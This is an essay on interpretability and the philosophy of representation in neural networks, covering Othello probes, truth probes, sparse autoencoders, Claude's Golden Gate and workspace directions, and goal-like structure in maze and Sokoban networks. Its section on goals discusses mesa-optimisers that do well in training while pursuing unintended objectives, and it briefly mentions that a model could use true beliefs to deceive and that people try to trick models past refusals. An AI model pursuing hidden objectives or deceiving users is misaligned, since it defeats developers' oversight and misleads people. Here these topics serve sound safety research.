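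A third approach appeals to structural resemblance. A map represents a town because distances on the map correspond to distances in the town. Li and colleagues found some resemblance of this kind. Their probes assign a vector to each square, and when they plotted these vectors and joined those of neighbouring squares, the result roughly resembled the board's grid. Untrained networks gave a more jumbled grid.

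Resemblance helps to explain why the 64 patterns together might represent a board rather than 64 unrelated facts, but resemblance alone can't determine what each pattern represents. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position and the rules the same, so a pattern for A1 resembles H8 equally well. The pattern is connected with A1 because the label "A1" in the input affects it. Resemblance alone can't explain error either. A map that puts a street in the wrong place for one town might be accurate for another, so something else has to determine which town the map is supposed to show.

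I think use and training history together are enough to rule out the contrived contents, but they don't settle whether the network represents the board or only the parts of it that affect the next move.

### Belief and truth

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require more than Harding does, because they want to know when a language model has something like a belief. They look for an internal difference between sentences the model treats as true and those it treats as false. They reject some critics' argument that language models can't know anything because they only predict the next word, which they say confuses a system's goal with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and keeping track of the truth helped them reproduce. The Othello network supports their view on a small scale, since information about the board helps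 it predict moves.

Their four standards are all matters of degree.

- *Accuracy*: the representation should mostly be right about things we would expect the model to get right.
- *Coherence*: it should be logically consistent, cover combinations of claims, and stay the same when a claim is reworded.
- *Uniformity*: one method of reading it should work across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model should use it, in the way a belief is used, to determine its output.

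We can apply them to the Othello network by treating "F5 is mine" as a claim. Its accuracy is high. Coherence is harder to judge, because the probe chooses one of three labels for each square, so the probe itself guarantees that no square is labeled both "mine" and "yours". Reaching the same board by a different order of moves is the closest thing to rewording a claim, and Vafa and colleagues' first score suggests that the network doesn't fully treat these orders as equivalent.

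Uniformity also depends on the choice of labels. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a direction in activation space that has to be reversed for some topics counts as a different method of reading. The direction for "black" would have to be reversed every turn, while the direction for "mine" works for both players. The edits show that the network uses the representation, at least to predict legal moves. This evidence supports the claim that the network represents squares, but not that it has the general mark of truth that Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for in language models.

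Probes for truth in language models have done much worse by these standards. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes classified new sentences accurately, but the data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some negated sentences. The probes were therefore detecting something other than truth in general.

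Burns and colleagues (2022) used coherence instead, searching without labels for a property that behaves consistently when a sentence is negated. This method also proved fragile. Many properties are coherent in this way, including "most Westerners believe this". Marks and Tegmark (2023) found signs that even closely related sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities, may have different truth directions. They also tested whether the model uses the supposed truth direction, by changing it and checking whether the model became worse at labelling statements "True" or "False".

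Testing whether a network represents an Othello board is easier than testing whether it represents truth. A short program can calculate the real board for any list of moves, including lists from random games, in which accidental correlations are less likely. A test for truth needs sentences whose truth is settled, and most true sentences of that kind are also widely accepted and easy to look up. It is also harder to test whether a network uses a representation of truth. An Othello network that represents the board should predict legal moves, whereas true beliefs would help a language model both to inform people and to deceive them.

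Herrmann and Levinstein regard Harding's third condition as redundant for their purposes, because anything that represents truth could give a sentence the wrong value. But the disjunction problem is more serious here. Suppose a probe finds that a model marks a popular myth as true. The model may be misrepresenting the truth, or it may be correctly representing what people generally say. Training on human writing rewards tracking what people say at least as much as tracking the truth, so the model's training history may favour popular opinion as the content of the mark, rather than the truth we want it to represent. To tell which it represents, we would need to know how the model uses the mark when popular opinion and truth differ.

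## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that a researcher has thought to look for, such as the owner of a disc or the truth of a sentence. Nobody has a complete list of the properties a language model might represent. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to break another network's activation vectors into simpler parts. Researchers don't decide beforehand what the parts should stand for, but examine and label them afterward.

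### More directions than dimensions

The method depends on two hypotheses. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a network represents properties as directions in its activation space, as the Othello network does with "mine" and "yours". According to the *superposition hypothesis*, which Elhage and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a layer can use more of these directions than it has units.

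Suppose a layer has only two units but has to keep track of three properties, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120° apart:

A = [1, 0], B = [−0.5, 0.87], C = [−0.5, −0.87].

A later layer reads a property by multiplying each number in the activation vector by the corresponding number in the property's direction, adding the products, and setting the total to zero if it is negative.

| Properties present | Activation vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
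|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [1, 0] | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | [−0.5, 0.87] | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | [0.5, 0.87] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later layer reads any single property perfectly, but two at once weaken each other and all three cancel out. So superposition works well only if the properties rarely occur together. That is plausibly true of text, since a passage has only a few of the many properties a language model could recognise. A layer with thousands of units also has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, and these interfere much less than the three in this example.

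Superposition would explain why researchers often learn little by inspecting one unit at a time. In the example, the second unit is positive for B, negative for C and zero for A, so its activation doesn't correspond to any one property.

### Training and labelling

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, then tries to rebuild x from the list:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

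x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The dot stands for multiplying number by number and adding, as above. Each fᵢ is the activation of one of the autoencoder's own units, or *latents*, and dᵢ is that latent's direction, a vector of length 1. A training program adjusts e, b, c and d to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term measures how badly the rebuilt vector x̂ matches x. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Because of the penalty, the autoencoder rebuilds each vector from a few latents, even if it has millions available.

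After training, each latent has a number but no label. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They then score the description by how well it predicts which new texts will activate the latent. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a good score shows only that the description separates the activating texts from the others, not what the latent's direction does in the network.

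### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known latent is the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is one of 34 million latents in the largest autoencoder.

The latent's label came from the inputs that activate it. The latent responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and even to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It was therefore not just matching a string of letters.

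Templeton and colleagues also held the latent at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, the altered model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the direction can affect what the model writes. But the latent never reaches such a high value in normal use, and a direction that only made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely could have a similar effect.

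Neither result shows what later layers normally do with the latent. A better test is to remove a latent when it is active at its ordinary strength, which Templeton and colleagues did with other latents. They asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Removing latents for Bryant and for California made "Sacramento" much less likely.

Even a successful intervention supports only a limited claim. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, researchers find activations that predict whether a model will refuse a request, then change those activations to make it refuse. They can conclude that the change works on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the change will work against new ways of tricking the model.

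### Two senses of "feature"

Researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input and for the internal state that responds to it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* traces this confusion through the literature. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside a network. Elhage and colleagues gave "the color red", a property of the input, as an example of a feature.

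Mixing the two senses can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a user asks the altered Claude about ice cream.

1. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is active in this conversation.
2. A feature is a property of the input.
3. So the user's input has the property of being about the Golden Gate Bridge.

The first statement is true of the latent, and the second is true of what the latent responds to. The third is false because the user never mentioned the bridge. We can avoid this mistake by calling the activity a vehicle and the bridge its content, since a vehicle can be present when the thing it stands for is not.

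The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model doesn't represent a property because the autoencoder has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in their largest autoencoder.

### The strong feature hypothesis

One explanation is that the autoencoder was still too small. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions the assumption behind this explanation in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He thinks there is good evidence that networks represent *many* properties as directions, but much less that they represent *all* or nearly all of them this way. Researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation (*monosemanticity*). Together, these assumptions imply the strong feature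 hypothesis, which holds that everything a network does is computation over such features, so a large enough catalogue of them would describe the network completely.

Smith argues against monosemanticity with the example of a program that repeats a step and counts the repetitions. The counter has a definite job but needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a latent like this, the texts that activate it might look meaningless to anyone who didn't know the procedure. Smith also found latents in small Pythia models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in the sentences he was studying, but judging by the texts that activated them most strongly, many of these latents seemed to have a more specific role.

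His argument against the claim about *all* properties comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a chess program has an inner representation of the board. It still has to choose a move from that representation, which is much the same problem as choosing one from the real board. It might look up a stored rule about how knights move, but something has to apply the rule. To avoid an endless regress, some part of the program must respond correctly without using another representation. The program's knowledge of how knights move could therefore be *tacit*, existing only in how its parts behave.

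A defender of the hypothesis could reply that it concerns a network's activations, and that tacit knowledge belongs to the weights connecting them. Every inner state could then still be made of features, but a catalogue of features would not fully describe the network because it would leave out the operations on them.

Smith's criticism matters more for checking every feature to show that a network contains nothing dangerous than for finding examples of a particular representation, because the exhaustive check requires the strong hypothesis.

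### Do autoencoders find the network's own parts?

If a network had a fixed set of features, large enough autoencoders should converge on it. Smith explains that they might learn combinations of features instead. For example, if a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes, an autoencoder with enough latents could learn the nine combinations, such as "red circle".

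The training penalty favours a single "red circle" latent over separate latents for "red" and "circle". If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and have length 1, the separate latents have a total activity of 2, while the single latent can rebuild the same vector with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The single latent hides the fact that the network uses separate directions for colour and shape.

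Larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely. Templeton and colleagues reported that a single "San Francisco" latent in an autoencoder with one million latents became two in the four-million-latent version and eleven in the largest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. It broke an "Einstein" latent into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

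Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that the autoencoders shared only 30% of their latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists this instability among the method's known problems, along with duplicate latents and latents that never activate. A dictionary can be useful without being unique, but a latent that appears in one dictionary and not another is poor evidence that the network has a corresponding part.

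An accurate label for a latent doesn't show that the network has learned the feature it describes. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights, and the latents' labels scored about as well as those for trained models. A random network still responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can find a latent for a particular word and a language model can describe it accurately. In that case, the label describes only the text that activates the latent.

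In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, either the latents' directions or their patterns of activity. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also tested autoencoders on artificial vectors built from known directions. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the directions.

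Some properties can't be represented by a single direction. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which need at least two dimensions. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Changing a day's position on the circle changed the model's answers accordingly. An autoencoder might give each day its own latent, but the list of latents would leave out the order of the days, which the model needs for its calculation.

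Two studies compared classifiers that use autoencoder latents with simple probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification tasks, including some with little data or unreliable labels. The latent-based classifiers sometimes did better on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) found that a linear probe recognised harmful requests almost perfectly, including unfamiliar kinds. Classifiers using a few latents did worse on the unfamiliar requests, and the team made autoencoders a lower priority. These results are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, since a linear probe also uses a direction, but they suggest that the autoencoders missed some useful directions.

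### When is a detector a representation?

Even if a latent corresponds to a real part of the network and has an accurate label, the philosopher William Ramsey would not call it a representation on that evidence alone. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argues that a state can respond reliably to something, and have useful effects, without representing it. For example, a gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and fires the cartridge. The pin carries information about the trigger and the gun depends on it, but we can explain how the gun works by treating the pin as one link in a causal chain. Anyone who says that a state represents something has to explain what it does beyond acting as such a link.

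The texts that activate the bridge latent show only that it is a detector. Removing or amplifying it can show that it affects the output, but a gun's firing pin also affects whether the gun fires, and we wouldn't say that the pin represents the trigger. Harding's requirement that a representation could be wrong doesn't obviously help. If the pin slips and fires the gun when nobody has pulled the trigger, it has malfunctioned, but we wouldn't say that it misrepresented the trigger.

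Ramsey is more willing to accept something that works like a map or model, which a system uses in place of the thing itself. The circle of weekdays comes closer to this, because its points are arranged like the days and the language model uses that arrangement to find the answer.

His standard may be too strict, since it would also exclude many detectors that neuroscientists call representations. A less demanding proposal is that a state is more than a link if many processes can use it for different purposes, even when the thing it stands for isn't in the input. The firing pin has only one use, but experiments can test whether a direction in a network has several.

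### Words the model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran experiments of this kind, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions that make the model likely to output a particular word, either immediately or later, instead of training an autoencoder and labelling its latents.

Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the final layer:

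J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged over the tokens in 1,000 texts because a direction might affect a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Averaging leaves the directions that generally prepare the model to say the word. Multiplying J_ℓ by the model's output weights gives one direction for every token in its vocabulary, so each direction is labeled with its token and nobody has to guess the label from examples.

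At any point in the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active above chance. They often correspond to words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. To test whether models use such directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one word's direction for another's.

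| Task | Exchange | Original answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many legs the animal that spins webs has | "Spider" for "ant" | 8 | 6 |
| Give the opposite of "small" in Chinese | English "big" for "long" | The Chinese for "big" | The Chinese for "long" |
| Name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage | "Spanish" for "French" | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
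| Continue the Spanish passage | "Spanish" for "French" | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Give the first letter of a line's length in characters | Numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties | F | S |
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the usual length | Numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties | Normal line break | Same line break |

In the Chinese example, the model uses the direction for "big" to find a word in another language, which suggests that the direction is more than a tendency to say the English word. The unchanged answers show that Claude can also use information about language or line length without these directions.

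Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the exchange produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answer, which suggests that the model works out the animal before the number of legs. This makes it less likely that exchanging "spider" changes the answer directly because its direction already contains some of the direction for "8".

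Gurnee and colleagues also used a separate method to find the intermediate concepts, then split each concept's vector into the part that the lens could describe and the rest. The lens part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the vector's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its original value.

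This is much better evidence of use than the label on a typical latent. The two methods also partly agree. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the autoencoder latents they examined aligned closely with the lens directions, but later layers amplified those latents especially strongly. Many of the others tracked grammar and other routine details.

### A workspace of symbols?

Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to a *global workspace*. According to global workspace theory, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, and this part is what we are conscious of. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The comparison matters to Ramsey's argument because it implies that one direction can serve many purposes.

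They tested this by swapping the directions for countries, months, animals and numbers in prompts that asked different things about them. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. Across all the prompts, the swaps produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. This suggests that some of the directions have several uses, but the evidence is weaker for others.

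Anthropic's summary of the research goes further, stating that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" when the researchers blocked these directions. The study's results were more uneven. The strongest version of the intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge. Claude's performance on mathematics problems also fell much less when it could write out its working.

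Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they welcome the findings but note that the model lacks the self-sustaining loops of activity found in the brain. They also say 25 concepts would far exceed the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. Gurnee and colleagues later found that many of the active words belong to one topic. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at once, and only one or two in any single layer.

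Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the lens scores concentrate on a few words, as they would expect of a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. By itself this is weak evidence, because a list of independent detectors could show the same pattern. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is more persuasive. They gave Claude sentences in which one word's vector was a mixture of two countries. In the early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other as the mixture changed. This is more like a symbol than Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors, which vary continuously.

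Classical symbols must also combine into structures. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens treats the workspace as a collection of separate concepts. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active but not which role each plays. The model may still represent the roles in a way the lens can't detect, as the role-filler experiments on GPT-OSS suggest.

The exchanges can't settle this, because they replace a word's direction at every token. If a sentence mentioned the same animal twice in different roles, the exchange would change both mentions. To show that these directions work as classical symbols, researchers would have to change the animal in only one role and find that Claude's answers changed only for that role.

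## Networks said to have goals

A goal concerns how things should become, whereas a network's representation of a disc on an Othello board concerns how things are. AI safety researchers would especially like to find goals inside networks, because a network can do well throughout training while pursuing something its developers never intended, and the developers may notice only when conditions change.

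Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or similar for those that score highly on an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". The program that trains a network is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that reduce the network's errors. The trained network may also be an optimiser, in which case they call it a *mesa-optimiser*, and its objective can differ from the training program's. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The network might search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour until it was tested with blue doors.

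Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimiser on this definition depends on its internal structure and the algorithm it physically implements, not on its behaviour alone. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Any behaviour also maximises some objective, if only "1 for doing exactly what a bottle cap does, and 0 for anything else".

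This definition is partly interpretive, because saying that something is "explicitly represented" is an interpretive claim. Take a circuit that receives three numbers and outputs the position of the largest, so that 3, 7 and 5 give 2. It selects the best of three plans if the numbers stand for how good the plans are, but the worst if they stand for costs. Similarly, a single logic gate can be read as computing AND or OR.

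The word "explicitly" is also hard to apply. One system might choose short routes by storing a number for each route's length and picking the smallest. Another might explore all routes at once and choose the one that reaches the destination first. Only the first system seems to represent length explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

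### A maze network trained to reach cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network with 3.5 million weights to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The network receives a picture of the maze and assigns a probability to each possible move. Training rewarded it only for reaching the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and sometimes to neither.

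Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate at a fork. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A formula was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. Without the first, accuracy fell to 75.9%. The straight-line distance improved the prediction slightly, although walls make it a poor guide to how far the network has to go.

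Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, positive activations marked the position of the cheese and moved when the cheese moved.

To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in the 11 channels with activations from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. A second measure gave weaker results. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the move probabilities by 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the location of the cheese, the 0.88% figure should have been close to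 zero, so they probably carry other information too.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers changed one of the layer's 32,768 activations by setting a point in one of the 11 channels to 5.5. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to it. Two moves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, give 0.6. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

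Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese as well. The edits were less effective for squares far from the path to the corner.

### A represented location and a represented goal

Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations. They have good evidence that the channels represent a location, but representing a location doesn't make it a goal. A network trained to avoid cheese would also have to track the cheese's location, and it could use the same 11 channels. Changing one activation would redirect this network too, but away from the marked square. The two networks would differ in the later weights, which turn the location into a move.

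The philosopher David Chalmers draws the distinction more generally in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that knowing which concepts are active in an AI system isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". Knowing the complete proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start one. Philosophers call belief and desire *propositional attitudes*, and Chalmers wants interpretability research to identify the attitude as well as the proposition. In these terms, the cheese channels are evidence of something like the belief that the cheese is in a certain place.

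Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, and took the difference. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" while the network ran, it became much less likely to head for the cheese. The effect was often, but not always, the same as hiding the cheese from the network, which suggests that the subtraction removed information about where the cheese was rather than something like a desire for it. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not make the network more likely to seek the cheese. If the vector encoded a desire, adding it should have had some effect, but a second copy of the same location need not.

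It is harder to tell whether the corner is a goal. The researchers made another vector by altering a maze so that its open squares reached further into the top-right corner, and taking the resulting difference in activations. Adding this vector made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it had no such effect. They suggest that the vector raises the priority of going there, which would be closer to a goal, but it may only carry the information that the corner is open. The network might not represent the corner as a goal, since a general tendency to move up and right would take it there in many mazes.

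Chalmers suggests that a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. The reading and the setting are separate states, so we can turn the thermostat's dial without changing the reading, and it then heats the room to a different temperature. We would have stronger evidence that the maze network has a goal if we could similarly make it head for something other than cheese without changing its information about the maze.

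### Plans in Sokoban networks

The evidence of planning is stronger in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The networks in these experiments have three layers, each of which runs three times before every move, and they carry their activations from one move to the next. Training rewards them for solving puzzles but doesn't give them a model of the game or a planning procedure.

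In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained two linear probes to make predictions about each square of the board. One predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the square, if at all, and the other predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board, so they were using information the network had computed. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

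To find out whether the network followed these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for a suitable move to those at the start of the longer one. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the longer route. The figures in brackets are for random directions of similar size, whose success varied widely from run to run.

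| Route that the researchers tried to change | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box's | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and tested it on difficult levels. Their probe for boxes could predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Edits based on the probe changed a box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if a trial counted as a success when any of the three other directions worked without trapping the box. Edits to the player's route succeeded only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% on the more generous count. The network's plan seems to consist mainly of what will happen to the boxes.

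The network sometimes walks in circles before pushing anything. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on all these Sokoban experiments, said on the podcast AXRP that the circles disappear if researchers let the network process the same picture several times. Walking in circles probably gives the network more time to plan before it makes a move that can't be undone.

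### Does the Sokoban network search?

A later analysis of the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how it builds a plan. The network has separate channels for each direction, and a high activation at a square means that a box or the player will move from there in that direction. The plan develops as follows:

1. The picture of the board produces positive activations around boxes and targets.
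2. Fixed patterns of weights extend these activations across the grid, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. A route continues straight more easily than it turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing it.
4. If a box could leave a square in two directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active.

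The researchers tested this account by removing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 channels that carry routes reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Removing the stored information from 37 randomly chosen route channels still caused a fall of 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also used the account to make the network plan further ahead. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although all its training levels were 10 by 10. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately.

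In 2024, the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They had looked for a representation of each plan's value and failed to find one. By 2025, they regarded the network as a mesa-optimiser. The mechanism they had found by then looks like a search, since partial routes grow, fail and compete.

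It is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the activations in the route channels as something like values, because the network takes the route with the stronger activations. Yet these activations don't reflect the length of a plan, even though training subtracts 0.1 points for every step. The network tends to choose shorter routes, but no activation represents that preference. It chooses them because they connect a box to a target sooner. This is a race of the kind described earlier, and the researchers exploited it to make the network take the longer of two routes.

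Other channels represent where the targets are, and the targets supply positive activations to the routes that lead to them. The network satisfies the definition if this counts as explicitly representing an objective. But the definition may require a separate state that the network uses to score its plans, like the setting on a thermostat, and the analysis doesn't show that there is one.

The edits also changed the networks' routes but not their goals. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the network took a longer route but still put every box on a target. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on their network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Reaching the same result by different means is good evidence that the networks' behaviour is directed towards solving the puzzle. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) treats this flexibility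 as an important mark of pursuing a goal.

Garriga-Alonso suggests that Sokoban encourages planning more strongly than mazes do. A network in a maze can head up and right and correct its mistakes later, but one wrong push can ruin a game of Sokoban. He describes another maze network that filled in dead ends by repeatedly treating any open square with walls on three sides as a wall, until only the correct route was left. Such a network solves the maze without scoring any route.

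### Rhymes planned in advance

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, also examined how it writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

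When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at this point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed it and added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", even though that doesn't rhyme. They inserted another word in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the new word about 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some of the features.

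This edit is closer to turning the thermostat's dial than the edits to the maze network are. The first line stayed the same, and the model changed the middle of the second line so that it could end with the new word. The feature therefore helps determine the word that the line leads up to. But a word to end on is a small and temporary goal, and the model presumably chose it to complete the rhyme. The experiment didn't find a state that represents the aim of rhyming.

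### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that a system can control something very well without representing it. His example was the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the valve that lets in steam. As the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

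Someone might have designed a computing device for the same job. It would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, and then move it. Watt's governor has no such steps. Its behaviour follows from an equation for the angle θ between the arms and the spindle:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

Here ω is the engine's speed, n depends on the gears, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r measures friction. A second equation describes how the angle affects the engine's speed by moving the valve.

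When the arms are steady and away from the spindle, the equation reduces to cos θ = g / (l(nω)²), so each speed has its own angle. This correspondence might suggest that the angle represents the speed, but van Gelder pointed out that it holds only when the system has settled. When the speed is changing, the arms lag behind. The speed and the angle continuously affect each other, and he argued that the equations explain this interaction better than representation does.

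In a 1998 reply, the philosopher William Bechtel argued that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because it carries information about the speed that the valve uses to control the engine. Watt added the arms for this purpose. The lag makes the information less accurate, but a speedometer can also lag and still represent speed. Bechtel's answer is persuasive if information and use are enough for representation. A critic who sees the arms as only a causal link, as Ramsey sees a firing pin, will think representation requires more.

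Even if Bechtel is right about the angle, no part of the governor has to represent the *desired* speed. The speed at which the engine settles depends on the gears, arms, linkage and load. The maze network may be similar. Some of its activations represent where the cheese is, but its tendency to approach the cheese may exist only in its weights.

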